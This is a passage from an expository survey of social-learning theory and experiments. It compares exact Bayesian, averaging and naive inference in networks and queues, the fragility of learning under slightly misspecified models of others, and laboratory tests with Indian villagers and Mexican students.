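If people pass on a 1 with probability 90% and a 0 with probability 60%, the content of a single message still becomes almost uninformative over a long chain, but whether the message arrives remains informative. For any chain of at least two steps, a message is more than twice as likely to arrive in state 1 as in state 0. The learner who uses only arrival therefore loses little. But the choice of feature matters, since that learner would learn nothing if people passed on 1s and 0s equally often.

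These limited learners discard evidence, but they do not count any of it twice, because each message reaches them through a separate chain. They also know exactly how likely messages are to flip. Jackson and colleagues' main result is that even slight uncertainty about these probabilities prevents exact reasoners from learning through long chains. If 0s and 1s each flip 10% of the time at every step, 50.6% of the messages that arrive after twenty steps are 1s when the state is 1. The share would be the same in state 0 if 0s became 1s 10.23% of the time and 1s became 0s 9.77% of the time. A learner who cannot rule out so small a bias cannot use this share to tell the two states apart, however many messages arrive.

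## Whether more people and more evidence repair the error

Golub and Jackson showed that people who average their neighbours' opinions can get the right answer if the group is large enough. Eyster and Rabin showed that naive people can become certain of the wrong state however large the group is. These results are compatible because, in both cases, a large group learns only if nobody's influence on its final view stays large.

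Suppose one person keeps 5% of the influence on everyone who comes later. If signals can be arbitrarily strong, that person may receive a misleading one strong enough to outweigh the other 95%, and the chance of this does not fall as more people arrive. If instead each person's influence shrinks towards zero, the final view combines many small contributions whose errors largely cancel. Dasaratha and He use similar reasoning to prove their condition for naive sequences.

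### Joining a group and joining a queue

"More people" means something different in each model. In Golub and Jackson's, everyone has a signal at the start, and the same people then talk for many rounds. A larger group starts with more signals, and a person's influence depends on their position in the network.

When people act in a queue and see all earlier actions, each newcomer adds more routes by which the first signal reaches those behind. If everyone is naive, the first signal therefore keeps half of the total weight however long the queue grows.

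Dasaratha and He show that averaging can be represented as a sequence. Each round becomes a block of new people who see only the block before, and only the first block receives signals. They trace the difference between the models to the weights, which add up to one for an averager, whereas a naive person gives every neighbour a weight of one.

The order of arrival also matters, and averagers who arrive one at a time do almost as badly as naive people. Suppose each person takes the simple average of their own signal and all the earlier views. The first signal then has a weight of 1/2 in every later view, the second 1/6, the third 1/12, and the jth 1/(j(j + 1)). The squares of these weights add up to about 0.29, so a late view is only as accurate as the average of about 3.4 independent signals.

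### The three rules on one scale

The table gives the effective number of signals under each rule, assuming that signals are normally distributed and that people can see their neighbours' full views. In the line, the ring and the star, the same people talk until their relative weights settle, and naive people add their neighbours' latest log-odds to their own in every round. In the other networks, each person acts once, and the figures describe the last person's view.

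| Network | Exact inference | Averaging | Naive inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of 3 | 3 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Ring of 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Star of 100 | 100 | 8.5 | 60 |
| Queue of 100, each sees everyone ahead | 100 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Queue of 100, each sees only the person just ahead | 100 | 3 | 100 |
| 100 people who all saw one source, and an observer who sees only them | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Neither shortcut is better throughout, but the largest gaps favour naive inference. In the star, averaging leaves the hub with a third of the influence. Naive agents don't divide their attention among their neighbours, and the hub's weight settles at √99, or about 10, times an outer agent's, which gives it only 9% of the total. In larger stars this share shrinks towards zero, so a naive star can learn where an averaging star cannot. (The naive group becomes wildly overconfident, since its log-odds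 grow about elevenfold in each round without any new evidence.)

The gap is even wider when each person sees only the person just ahead. Naive people then count every signal once, but averagers who give equal weight to their own signal and the view of the person ahead halve the weight of all earlier evidence at every step. The most recent person therefore has half of the influence.

### A new signal in every round

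In all of these networks each person has a single signal, so nothing can correct an early error except other people's first signals. If everyone keeps receiving evidence, later signals might outweigh a bad start. Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues (2012), in *Non-Bayesian social learning*, study agents who do two things in every round:

1. Each agent applies Bayes' rule to its own belief and its new private signal.
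2. It then takes a weighted average of the result and the beliefs that its neighbours reported in the previous round. The weights are fixed and positive, and they add up to one.

Jadbabaie, Molavi, Sandroni and Tahbaz-Salehi prove that in any strongly connected network of fixed size, everyone eventually learns whatever the group's signals can jointly reveal. This holds even if the most influential agent receives no useful signals and the only well-informed agent has a small direct influence on a few others. Nobody needs to know where the useful evidence comes from. In Golub and Jackson's model, by contrast, people who average their neighbours' beliefs reach the truth only if the group keeps growing and nobody stays prominent.

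The reason is easiest to see in a variant where agents average log-odds and then add their new signal in full. Suppose A receives a signal in every round, B receives none, and each gives equal weight to both views. After the next round of averaging, both views contain half of each signal, and further averaging leaves that half unchanged. Signals from the first and hundredth rounds therefore end up with the same weight, so an unlucky start matters less as signals accumulate.

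Unequal influence then slows a group's learning but does not stop it. In a star network of 100 people who all average log-odds, each round adds the equivalent of 8.5 signals out of 100, and this continues indefinitely. Molavi and colleagues show that such a group becomes confident at a rate equal to the average informativeness of its members' signals, weighted by their influence. If only one person in the star receives useful signals, the group learns 50 times as fast when that person is the hub as when they are not.

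### Which rules learn from endless evidence

Molavi and colleagues also ask which features of a rule make this work. The central one is *unanimity*, meaning that an agent keeps its belief when all its neighbours share it. For agents who combine log-odds, this means that the weights on the latest beliefs add up to one.

If the weights add up to 1.1 instead, each round increases the weight of all earlier evidence by 10%, so each round's signals end up with 1.1 times the weight of the next round's. By the formula used earlier for queues, the final view is worth at most 2.1/0.1, or 21, rounds of signals, and the group may become certain of the wrong state. If the weights add up to 0.9, old evidence fades. A signal has about a tenth of its original weight after 22 rounds, and the group stays uncertain forever. Molavi and colleagues prove both results for a broad class of rules.

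People can pay less attention to others over time and still learn, provided the decline is slow enough. Everyone still learns if the weight on others falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds. If it falls faster than 1/t^(1 + 1/d), where d is the network's diameter, people without useful signals of their own may stop listening before the evidence reaches them. In a network ten steps across, that threshold is an exponent of 1.1.

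The other condition limits how far a rule may lean towards extreme opinions. One family of rules raises each neighbour's probability for a state to some power, averages the results, takes the corresponding root and rescales the answers to add up to one. A power of 1 gives simple averaging, a power close to 0 gives log-odds averaging, and −1 gives the harmonic mean. Agents are certain to learn the truth for all powers from −1 to 1. Outside that range, agents who satisfy unanimity fail to learn it for some networks and signals, because a rule that distorts opinions enough can move them away from the truth even when the evidence supports it.

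These results assume that each agent keeps the same kind of rule. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) proves that all agents still learn if they use different rules and change them from round to round, as long as every rule meets conditions like these and who observes whom stays fixed.

They also show that no such group can become confident faster than an imaginary agent who receives, in each round, whichever of the group's signals most strongly favours the truth. With ten people and signals that are 70% accurate, at least one signal almost always points to the truth, so the limit is about 0.85 log-odds per round. One person alone gains 0.34 on average, and ten people who pooled their signals would gain 3.4. The group can therefore gain confidence at most 2.5 times as fast as one person, and adding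 more people would not raise this limit.

### Three people who would do better apart

Eyster and Rabin reach the opposite conclusion for a group that seems no less able to learn the truth. Three players, A, B and C, take turns for ever. Each receives a new signal at every turn and sees all earlier actions, which reveal the actors' beliefs. Any of them could ignore the other two and still learn the truth, because their own signals never stop.

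Naive players who move repeatedly may not learn the truth. In their first four moves, they overcount early signals exactly as an ordinary naive queue does. After that, they avoid some of the double counting because they remember their own earlier moves, but each signal's weight still settles at about 1.62 times that of the next one, as in a queue where each person sees the last two people.

Late in the game, a player's view is therefore only as accurate as one based on 4.2 signals, however many the three have received. A player who had ignored the others would have done better from the fifth private signal onwards. With the normally distributed signals used earlier, each of which is misleading 31% of the time, the three become certain of the wrong state about 15% of the time. Alone, each would eventually have become certain of the right state. Eyster and Rabin add that naive players could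 still end up confident and wrong even if exact reasoners were present.

### Where the two results part

Both groups receive endless private signals and use them correctly, but they differ in the total weight they give to views they have already heard. If A, B and C all hold log-odds of 2 and no new signal arrives, people who follow a unanimous rule stay at 2. Naive people treat their neighbours' agreement as new evidence and move above 2. If all three acted at once in every round, and each added up the three latest log-odds, the total weight would be 3. Their final view would contain only as much information as two rounds of evidence, or six signals.

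Adding signals together is correct when people first compare independent ones, and leaving beliefs unchanged is correct once everyone has heard everything. A fixed rule has to use the same total weight in both situations, and only a total of one keeps old evidence from gaining or losing influence.

People who reach unanimity by averaging their log-odds end up with too little confidence. Three people who do this, each with a new 70% signal in every round, favour the right state about as often as if they pooled their signals, but their log-odds grow by only 0.34 per round on average, as fast as one person's alone. If they needed to be 99% sure before acting, they would wait about three times as long as necessary.

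The effect of a total slightly different from one depends on how long the group learns. A total of 1.01 makes mistaken certainty possible, but the final view still carries about as much information as 200 rounds of signals. The damage grows gradually as the total moves away from one, although the theorems divide rules sharply into those under which the group learns and those under which it may not.

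### When the state keeps moving

The models so far assume a fixed truth, so old evidence is as useful as new. Prices and job markets change, and a rule that gives equal weight to all past signals would leave people with outdated estimates of them. Frongillo, Schoenebeck and Tamuz (2017), in *Social Learning in a Changing World*, study a state that takes a random step in every period. Each agent receives a new measurement of the state and sees its neighbours' previous estimates, which can reveal at most the previous period's state.

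Suppose that everyone sees everyone, the group is very large, and both the daily step and the measurement error have a variance of 1. Each person gives weight w to their own measurement and the rest to the average of yesterday's estimates. The average squared error is then

w² + (1 − w)² / (1 − (1 − w)²).

The first term is the noise in the person's own measurement. The second is a lag that arises because yesterday's estimates already contained estimates from the day before. Everyone shares this lag, so adding more people does not reduce it.

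| How people form their estimates | Weight on own measurement | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, from their own measurements | 0.62 | 0.618 |
| Naively, taking others' estimates as independent | 0.50 | 0.583 |
| With the best weight, given what others do | 0.55 | 0.555 |
| With the best weight that all could agree on | 0.59 | 0.550 |
| Knowing yesterday's state exactly | 0.50 | 0.500 |

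Frongillo and colleagues prove that no fixed averaging rule achieves the result in the last row, however large the group. They also show that when each person chooses the weights that are best for themselves, everyone can end up worse off than with well-chosen fixed weights, as in the third and fourth rows. People who rely more on their own measurements give others fresher information, but they have no reason to consider that benefit when choosing their weights.

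People can remove the lag if they also remember their estimate of the state two days ago. They can then subtract its contribution from yesterday's average and recover yesterday's state. Frongillo and colleagues prove that when everyone sees everyone else, remembering this one number is enough to make the best possible use of all the measurements.

People without that memory can obtain the same correction from neighbours who differ in how well informed they are. *Learning from Neighbours about a Changing State* (Dasaratha, Golub and Hak, 2023) gives an example in which many news outlets learn yesterday's state from the same source and combine it with their own measurements of today's. A reader sees only their reports, a day late. If the outlets' measurement errors have a variance of 1, each outlet gives equal weight to its measurement and to the source. The average report the reader sees is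 then halfway between yesterday's state and that of the day before, and following more outlets does not help the reader tell the two states apart.

Now suppose that the error variance of half the outlets rises to 4, so they give their own measurements a weight of only 1/5. If the state was 10 two days ago and 13 yesterday, the good outlets report 11.5 on average and the poor ones 10.6. A reader who knows the weights can recover yesterday's state as 8/3 × 11.5 − 5/3 × 10.6 = 13. With 100 outlets, the reader's squared error about yesterday's state falls from about 0.25 to 0.04, even though no outlet has improved.

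Dasaratha and colleagues prove that this works in a wide class of large random networks if everyone has many neighbours, with at least two levels of signal accuracy among them. If all signals are equally accurate, learning falls short in every network. An earlier version, *Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment* (Dasaratha, Golub and Hak, 2018), adds that giving one person a nearly worthless signal can help everyone, including that person, who then just repeats the group's old view, which the others can subtract.

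Perfect correction needs very large neighbourhoods, but the benefit also appears in networks of ordinary size. The 2018 paper calculates the effect in 43 village networks in rural India, where people have 19 neighbours on average. In the great majority of villages, the median estimate among people with electricity would improve if the 8% of people without it had much worse signals.

Simple averaging can learn a fixed state in suitable conditions, but it cannot make this correction, which requires negative weights. Dasaratha and colleagues prove that where people observe one another, naive people never come close to knowing yesterday's state, and neither do exact reasoners whenever their best weights are all positive. But a moving state limits the damage from a bad start, since early signals lose their relevance.

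### What would settle the dispute

The theorems are compatible, so proving another would not show which applies to real groups. Finding out requires measuring how much weight a signal from one round has in a person's view in late rounds, relative to an equally strong signal from the next round. A group that keeps receiving evidence will learn if this ratio is one, but it can become certain of something false if the ratio stays above one.

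An experimenter could measure the ratio by giving every group member a new signal each round, asking for beliefs instead of choices, and estimating how strongly the final beliefs depend on each round's signals. Ten rounds might be enough. The first signal would then count about 2.4 times as much as the last if the ratio were 1.1, and 76 times as much if it were Eyster and Rabin's 1.62. The experiment would also have to compare groups with fixed membership to groups that newcomers keep joining, because averagers who do well in fixed groups can fail when newcomers keep arriving.

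## Whether small misjudgements of other people matter

Naive people misjudge others badly because they overlook that others have been watching too. Locally Bayesian agents make a smaller mistake by treating their own neighbourhood as the whole network. Some theorems show that a person with an almost correct picture of others need not learn almost as well as an exact reasoner. These theorems concern people with a *misspecified model*, a belief about others that gives the truth zero probability, so no amount of evidence can lead them to it. In this section, a group learns if its members' beliefs or actions settle on the correct ones with probability one.

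### A slight error about tastes

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, study a very large population whose members choose repeatedly between two options, such as whether to buy a product. The state is the product's quality, which can be any number in some range. Each person receives one private signal about it at the start. In every round, each person sees the choice of someone they meet at random, but nobody sees how a purchase turned out. People's choices also depend on their tastes. If people know how tastes are distributed, they all learn the quality, because a better product has more buyers and a large enough sample reveals the share of people who buy.

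In a simple example, quality ω lies between −2 and 2, and a person with taste θ buys if ω + θ is positive. Tastes are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but everyone thinks the standard deviation is 0.99. They therefore misjudge the share of people in any range of tastes by at most about half a percentage point. If everyone believes that quality is ω, a share Φ(ω) of them buy, but they expect the share to be Φ(ω/0.99).

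Frick and colleagues explain their result with a simplified version in which people see very many choices in each round and revise their belief to fit the latest ones. Suppose the quality is 1 and the first round has led everyone to believe so, give or take a tiny error:

1. Because everyone believes that the quality is 1, 84.1% of people buy.
2. They expected 84.4%, because they underestimate how many people dislike the product enough to refuse it.
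3. They explain the shortfall by lowering their estimate of the quality to 0.99, at which they would expect exactly 84.1%.
4. Now that everyone believes 0.99, only 83.9% buy, which is again fewer than they expect, so they lower their estimate to 0.98.

Each round multiplies the belief by 0.99. It falls to 0.5 after 69 rounds and to 0.1 after 230, and it converges to 0 whatever the quality is. At that limit, people expect half the population to buy and see half buy, so they observe no evidence that they are wrong.

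The error compounds because the share of buyers depends on people's beliefs about the quality, not on the quality itself. The initial signals do depend on the quality, but people give them less and less weight as they see more choices. Frick and colleagues say that learning becomes "decoupled" from the state.

A different small error leads to a different final belief. If people also think the average taste is −0.01 when it is 0, each new estimate of the quality is 0.99 times the old one plus 0.01, and everyone ends up certain that the quality is 1. Frick and colleagues prove that for any distribution of tastes and any chosen state, some arbitrarily small error makes almost everyone certain of that state, whatever the true state is. If people's only error is to put the average taste 0.01 too low, they raise their estimate by 0.01 in every round until it reaches the top of the range. Buyers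 could make this error if a seller pays for fake recommendations and they slightly underestimate how many there are.

With some errors, the final belief still depends partly on the state. If people overestimate the standard deviation by 1%, the belief grows in magnitude by 1% a round, so it ends at 2 if it starts above zero and at −2 if it starts below. For a broad class of distributions, any error, however small, leaves only finitely many possible final beliefs, and a range of true qualities leads to each one.

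A single learner who makes the same mistake does much better. Suppose someone watches a series of purchases in which the share of buyers is Φ(ω), where ω is the true quality, whatever anyone believes. With the same 1% error, this person settles on 0.99ω. The error shrinks the estimate by 1% once, while in the population it does so in every round. Small errors can still matter for a single learner, though. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) gives an example in which two explanations fit the evidence equally well, one in which the learner is to blame and one in which circumstances are, and an arbitrarily small error changes which one the learner comes to believe.

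The 69 rounds come from the simplified version. In the full model, people apply Bayes' rule to everything they have seen, which in the long run gives the choices from all rounds about equal weight, so each new choice changes the average less. In the numerical case, the belief after t rounds falls in proportion to t^(−0.01), so the number of rounds must grow about 10³⁰-fold for the belief to halve. With a 10% error, it must grow about a thousandfold. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that at any fixed date beliefs vary continuously with the size of the error. Their theorem therefore describes where a slight error eventually leads, but Bayesian people may take so long to get there that it hardly matters. People who trust recent choices more than old ones would drift much faster.

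### Few possible states, and people who know better

In the simplified version, people keep a belief as long as it predicts the share of buyers they see more closely than any other belief does. A small error then does no harm if quality can take only a few values. Suppose it can only be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. People who believe it is 1 expect 84.4% to buy and see 84.1%. The next closest prediction is 97.8%, for a quality of 2, so they keep their belief.

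Frick and colleagues prove that for any finite set of states, people learn if their error is small enough, but the error they can tolerate shrinks to zero as states are added. If quality comes in steps of 0.01, people whose estimate starts at 1 drift down to about 0.5 before the next step becomes too large to take. With steps of 0.001, they drift to about 0.05. Frick and colleagues suggest that a central bank or a consumer agency might do better to release only vague information, because people who need to distinguish only a few cases are less likely to be led astray by one another.

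A minority who know the true distribution of tastes can also keep everyone else's beliefs close to the true quality, because the minority's choices still depend on it. Suppose the true quality is 1, and 10% of people know the distribution of tastes and how many others are mistaken about it. The others settle on a quality of about 0.90, where the share of people they expect to choose an action equals the share they see choosing it. If only 1% of people are informed, the others settle on about 0.46.

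This minority has to be exactly right about how many people are mistaken. If they are even slightly wrong, they too see a different share of buyers than they expect. The difference disappears only if they believe the same as everyone else, since the number of mistaken people then doesn't affect the share who buy. Their beliefs therefore drift along with the others', and almost everyone can again become certain of the same arbitrary state.

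If people received new private signals in every round, their beliefs would also depend on the true state, and their long-run beliefs would vary continuously with the error. But if the signals are weak, those beliefs can still end up far from the truth.

### Misjudging how many people copy

The contrary results come from queues in which some people act only on their own evidence. *Informational herding with model misspecification* (Bohren, 2016) studies a queue with two possible states of the world, where a share p of people see all earlier choices and the rest see only their own signal. Those who see earlier choices believe this share is p̂. Naive inference is the extreme case where p is 1 and p̂ is 0.

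Bohren proves that people learn if their estimate of the share who see the queue is within a certain range around the true share. To find the limits of that range, suppose that signals are 70% accurate, half of all people see the queue, the state is 1, and those who see the queue have become nearly sure of it. They all choose 1, but 30% of the others choose 0, so 85% of all choices are 1 and 15% are 0. Observers know that only someone acting alone would choose 0, so for each 0 they subtract the full weight of a signal, 0.85, from the log-odds of state 1. They stay confident only if they add more than 0.85 × 15/85, or 0.15, for each 1.

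Now suppose that they are nearly sure of 0, although the state is 1. Then 65% of all choices are 0 and 35% are 1, and the mistake lasts only if they value each 0 at more than 0.85 × 35/65, or 0.46. People therefore learn if they value a choice that agrees with the prevailing view at between 0.15 and 0.46; the correct value is 0.27. In terms of p̂, they must believe that between 28% and 69% of people see the queue.

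If they believe fewer than 28% do, they mistake too many copied choices for independent evidence and may become certain of the wrong state. If they believe more than 69% do, they give agreement so little weight that a few dissenters can always revive their doubts, and their beliefs never settle. The table gives the limits for other values of p.

| True share who see the queue | People learn if they believe the share is between |
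|---|---|
| 50% | 28% and 69% |
| 90% | 85% and 94% |
| 99% | 98.5% and 99.4% |

The range narrows as fewer people act alone. If fewer than 29% of people see the queue, those who do have enough independent evidence to learn even if they think nobody else sees it.

The direction of the error also affects when a public information campaign should start and whether it can stop. Bohren considers parents who refuse vaccines because they have seen other parents refuse. If parents underestimate how much others copy, a health agency should respond early, because changing their minds later takes stronger evidence. It can stop once the right choice has taken hold. If parents overestimate copying, the agency has to keep going, because even a correct consensus breaks down when the campaign ends.

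Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, extend this analysis to people whose models are wrong in different ways, such as through partisan bias or overreaction to evidence. They give a criterion for which beliefs can last, and conditions under which people disagree for ever. They also find that people with approximately correct models learn the true state. Frick and colleagues attribute the difference from their own result to an assumption in both of these papers that either some people act only on their private signals or new public signals keep arriving.

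Without such a source of evidence, a queue can be fragile even with two states. Everyone in it sees the same history, so people know that once they are all nearly certain, they would make almost the same choices in either state. They might expect 80% of people to choose 1 in state 1 and 79.9% in state 0. This difference shrinks as they become more certain, so any fixed error in their expectations eventually exceeds it and can push their beliefs the wrong way. In Frick and colleagues' main model, people meet at random and assume that if the state were different, others would have found out and acted differently. They therefore expect the share choosing 1 to differ widely between two states, so a small error doesn't matter.

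An error about which choices are visible can also prevent learning with only two states. Zhao (2026), in *Social Learning with Selective Sampling*, considers people who see some kinds of choice more often than others, as on a website that displays purchases but not refusals. People who know how likely each choice is to appear can correct for this. Suppose instead that they believe every purchase appears, when 1% do not. They then take any gap in the record as proof of a refusal, so after a missing purchase the next person thinks state 1 at most 50% likely before considering their own signal. If 31% of signals are misleading, at least about 0.3% of people will choose wrongly in state 1, however many people have chosen before them. Had they known about the missing 1%, the error rate would have gone to zero. Zhao proves that no margin of error is safe for every way of displaying choices, but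 a small enough error may still be harmless for a particular one.

### Thinking slightly too little of others

Some errors make a group learn better. *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2023) studies people who judge their own signals correctly but underrate everyone else's. It uses the standard model with two states and two actions, in which people act one at a time after seeing all earlier actions, and signals can be arbitrarily strong.

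Suppose the chance that a signal alone leaves someone with a belief in state 1 below a small number x is proportional to x^α, so strong signals are rarer when α is larger. People believe the exponent for others' signals is α̃, and they are condescending if α̃ is larger than α. If they are right about others' signals (α̃ = α), the expected total number of mistakes is infinite when α is 1 or more.

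After n people in a row have made the same choice, the next person's remaining doubt is roughly n^(−1/α̃) before they consider their own signal. They break the herd only if their signal outweighs the others' choices. This happens with probability of order n^(−α/α̃) if the herd is wrong, but only n^(−(α+1)/α̃) if it is right, because strong signals rarely point the wrong way. If these probabilities add up to infinity as n grows, somebody is certain to break the herd eventually, but if their sum is finite, the herd may last forever.

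The table shows four cases in which the true exponent is 1.

| Exponent people believe | Chance that the nth person breaks a wrong herd | Chance that the nth person breaks a right herd | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (overrating others) | n^(−1.25) | n^(−2.5) | A wrong herd may last for ever |
| 1 (correct) | n^(−1) | n^(−2) | Everyone is right in the end, but the expected number of mistakes is infinite |
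| 1.5 (mildly underrating others) | n^(−0.67) | n^(−1.33) | The expected number of mistakes is finite |
| 2 (greatly underrating others) | n^(−0.5) | n^(−1) | No herd lasts, right or wrong |

After a thousand wrong choices in a row, the next person breaks the herd about once in 1,000 cases if people are correct about others and once in 100 if they are mildly condescending. After a thousand right choices, the chances are one in a million and one in 10,000, respectively. Mild condescension makes both kinds of herd more fragile, but a right herd still has a good chance of lasting.

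Arieli and colleagues prove that this holds whenever α̃ exceeds α by less than 1. Each person chooses a little worse than they could with the same information, but their choice reveals more of their own signal to those who come later. Brandl and colleagues note that a planner who could dictate people's strategies could reproduce this behaviour.

People who overrate others' signals follow them too readily, so their choices reveal less, and a wrong herd can last. By the theorem, any overrating, however slight, makes this possible, but it can still be extremely unlikely. With an α of 1 and an α̃ of 0.99, successive people's chances of breaking a wrong herd add up to about 100, so the probability that it lasts forever is of the order of e^(−100).

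Bohren's thresholds follow the same pattern. People who overestimate how much others copy, like those who underrate others' signals, give less weight to choices that agree with the prevailing view. A modest error of this kind can't make them certain of the wrong state, but a large one prevents them from ever settling on a belief. Underestimating copying makes a wrong consensus harder to escape.

Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024) show in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* that when a person's model is wrong, some ways of updating can do better than Bayes' rule.

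### Assuming that others share one's tastes

A common source of such errors is *taste projection*, which means overestimating how many people share one's own preferences. Gagnon-Bartsch (2014), in *Inferential Errors in Social Learning and Markets*, cites evidence that people overestimate how many others share their views on income redistribution or support their preferred candidate. People with different tastes make different errors, so they can draw opposite conclusions from observing the same choices.

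One of Gagnon-Bartsch's examples concerns investors who choose between two assets without knowing which is safer. Some want safety, and others want the higher return that comes with risk. Suppose asset A is safer and 75% of investors want safety. If everybody knew which asset was safer, 75% would choose A.

If projection is strong, each type thinks it is the majority. The investors who want safety see that most people choose A and correctly conclude that it is safe. Those who want high returns assume that most people want high returns too, so they conclude from the same choices that A must be the risky asset. They also choose A, so everyone does. Both types now see even more support for A than they expected, which makes them more confident. The investors who want high returns, a quarter of the total, hold the wrong asset and are sure it is the right one.

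If projection is weaker, the return-seekers know they are a minority, but beliefs may never settle. Suppose the investors who want safety think 80% of people are like them, while the return-seekers think 55% of people want safety. When nearly everyone is confident that A is safe, the majority expects 80% of people to choose A but sees only 75%. They attribute the shortfall to private information that A is risky, and begin to doubt their correct conclusion. Gagnon-Bartsch finds that beliefs and behaviour then cycle, like fads.

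Projection can also lead people to mistake popularity for quality. If a restaurant is full because its cuisine is popular, a diner who underestimates that popularity will overrate the cooking. Learning about tastes from others' choices may not correct the bias, because people who overlook differences in what others believe may end up even more convinced that their own taste is the most common.

Misjudgements of other people's tastes need not cancel out across a population. Frick and colleagues find that people's average long-run belief about the state of the world can be badly wrong even if their beliefs about the distribution of tastes are correct on average.

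### Telling fragile settings from robust ones

These results depend on how much people's choices still vary with the state when nearly everyone is confident, and on how far people's expectations of those choices are from the truth. In Bohren's queue with 90% of people watching, 97% choose 1 when the state is 1 and the watchers are sure of it. When the state is 0 but the watchers are equally sure it is 1, 93% choose 1. This four-point difference never disappears, so small errors do no harm. In a queue where everybody watches, the difference shrinks to zero. The number of possible states also matters, because a small error is more likely to move people to a new belief if a nearby one fits slightly better.

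An experimenter could show groups the same misleading early choices, so that they were equally confident, while varying the true state between groups. If the groups' later choices were the same in both states, their beliefs would no longer depend on the evidence. To measure how far participants misjudge others, the experimenter could also ask what share of people they expected to choose each option in each state, and compare their answers with what people did.

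Outside the laboratory, how much small misjudgements matter depends mainly on how soon people find out for themselves. Diners learn whether a restaurant is good when they eat there, so their choices continue to depend on its quality. The long-term health effects of a new product take years to appear, and voters cannot see how a candidate will perform in office until after the election. Frick and colleagues give both as examples of their model. In such cases people rely mainly on one another, and small misjudgements have the most time to accumulate. Frick and colleagues add that stopping the exchange early could then make people better off on average, which never happens when people understand one another correctly.

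## What people do in experiments

Exact inference, averaging and naive inference often lead to the same choice, so it is hard to tell from people's choices which one they use. For example, Carol, the third person in the queue, picks the same restaurant whether she reasons exactly or naively. Experimenters therefore test people in situations where the rules lead to different choices.

### Repeated guesses in a network

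Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, ran the same game with 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, and 350 students at ITAM, a selective university in Mexico City. Participants played in networks of seven. The experimenters picked one of two bags at random. One held five yellow balls and two blue ones, and the other had the colours reversed. Each participant saw one ball from the bag, a signal that was right five times in seven, and then guessed the bag in every round after seeing all of their neighbours' past guesses. Games lasted six rounds on average. Everyone had a map of the network and a written record of the guesses, so nobody had to rely on memory. In India, a correct guess in the round that counted for payment earned most of a day's wage.

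Chandrasekhar and colleagues compared exact inference with a majority rule, under which people adopt the most common guess of the previous round among themselves and their neighbours, and keep their own guess in a tie. They designed the networks to tell the two rules apart, which depends on whether a network contains *clans*. These are groups where each member has at least as many links inside the group as outside it. As in the close-knit groups described earlier, clan members who all follow the majority rule never change their guesses once they agree.

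Suppose, for example, that A, B and C all know one another, and so do E, F and G. C and E also know each other, and both of them know D. A, B and C see signals for 0, and the other four see signals for 1. Under the majority rule, C counts three 0s and two 1s in every round, while A and B see only 0s, so all three choose 0 for ever. Exact reasoners would correct the mistake as follows:

1. In the second round, everyone follows the majority of the signals they can see, so C chooses 0 and E chooses 1.
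2. E has seen the first guesses of C, D, F and G. C's second guess would have been 1 unless A and B had both seen 0, so E now knows all seven signals. There are four 1s and three 0s, and E chooses 1 in the third round.
3. C realises that E would have chosen 0 in the third round if F or G had seen 0. C therefore learns that both saw 1, and switches to 1 in the fourth round.
4. A and B copy C, who sees everyone they see, and switch to 1 in the fifth.

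All four tests from Chandrasekhar and colleagues apply to this example. If everyone reasons exactly and knows that the others do, the clan should not stay with its mistake, and A should always copy C's last guess. The other two tests hold for an exact reasoner even if its neighbours are naive. E should never change its guess after learning which signal has the majority, and C should ignore all of A's guesses except the first, because A sees nobody whom C doesn't see. The table shows how often participants departed from these predictions, with the number of cases in brackets.

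| Behaviour | Indian villagers | Mexican students |
|---|---|---|
| A clan stays with a wrong guess that exact reasoners would have given up | 94.6% (74) | 30.3% (33) |
| A person fails to copy a neighbour who sees everyone they see | 82.9% (140) | 54.5% (112) |
| A person who could know the majority signal drops it when the majority rule says to | 94.5% (73) | 60.0% (35) |
| A person responds to later guesses from a neighbour who sees nobody new | 93.1% (159) | 61.4% (57) |

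Chandrasekhar and colleagues then fitted a model in which some people follow the majority rule and the others, who know how common each type is, reason exactly. The best-fitting share of exact reasoners was 10% among the villagers and 50% among the students. The standard errors are 13 and 18 percentage points, so the villagers' share could well be zero and the students' could be anywhere from about 14% to 86%.

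The two rules also predict the same guess in most cases. In an earlier version, *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (2015), the majority rule accounted for 86% to 88% of the villagers' guesses and exact inference for 82%, so the conclusion depends on the minority of cases where the predictions differ. For the same reason, Chandrasekhar and colleagues put little weight on an experiment by Choi, Gale and Kariv, who found that people in networks of three behaved much like exact reasoners. Averagers would have behaved in almost the same way in networks that small.

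Mistakes complicate the estimates further. In the second round, people following either rule should guess with the local majority, yet about 13% of guesses in each country went against it. The exact reasoners in the fitted model assume that nobody makes mistakes, and by the fourth round 58% of sessions had reached a point that such a reasoner would think impossible. Chandrasekhar and colleagues could not fit a model whose reasoners allow for mistakes because it would take too long to compute. They estimate that if the ordinary exact model took one second for a six-round game, this one would take about 377 million years. Someone who sensibly allowed for neighbours' mistakes might therefore look naive in their tests.

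The gap between villagers and students may come from education, but the two experiments also took place six years apart, in different countries and with different supervision. If villagers do follow the majority rule in daily life, many could settle on wrong beliefs. Chandrasekhar and colleagues simulated the rule on the real networks of 75 Indian villages, with signals that were 60% accurate. On average, 20% to 25% of households got stuck with the wrong answer, and in the worst village more than 45% did.

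Other laboratory results fit neither rule well. Grimm and Mengel (2020), in *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks*, also gave participants one signal each and let them respond to one another repeatedly. The naive averaging model matched more individual decisions than the exact one, but each model correctly predicted only 25% to 30% of the beliefs groups settled on. After testing more rules, Grimm and Mengel concluded that people discount neighbours whose information overlaps, which an averager with fixed weights would not do, but more crudely than an exact reasoner would. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz found that participants imitated others less than either exact inference or averaging predicted, even after they added random errors to the models or let people give extra weight to their own views.

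People may do better when they can say where their information came from. In a field experiment with Harvard undergraduates by Möbius and colleagues, the results favoured a model in which people label each piece of news with its source and so avoid counting it twice. Chandrasekhar and colleagues suggest that people use something like averaging when sources are hard to label. In their games, participants could pass on only a guess.

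### Four people at a time

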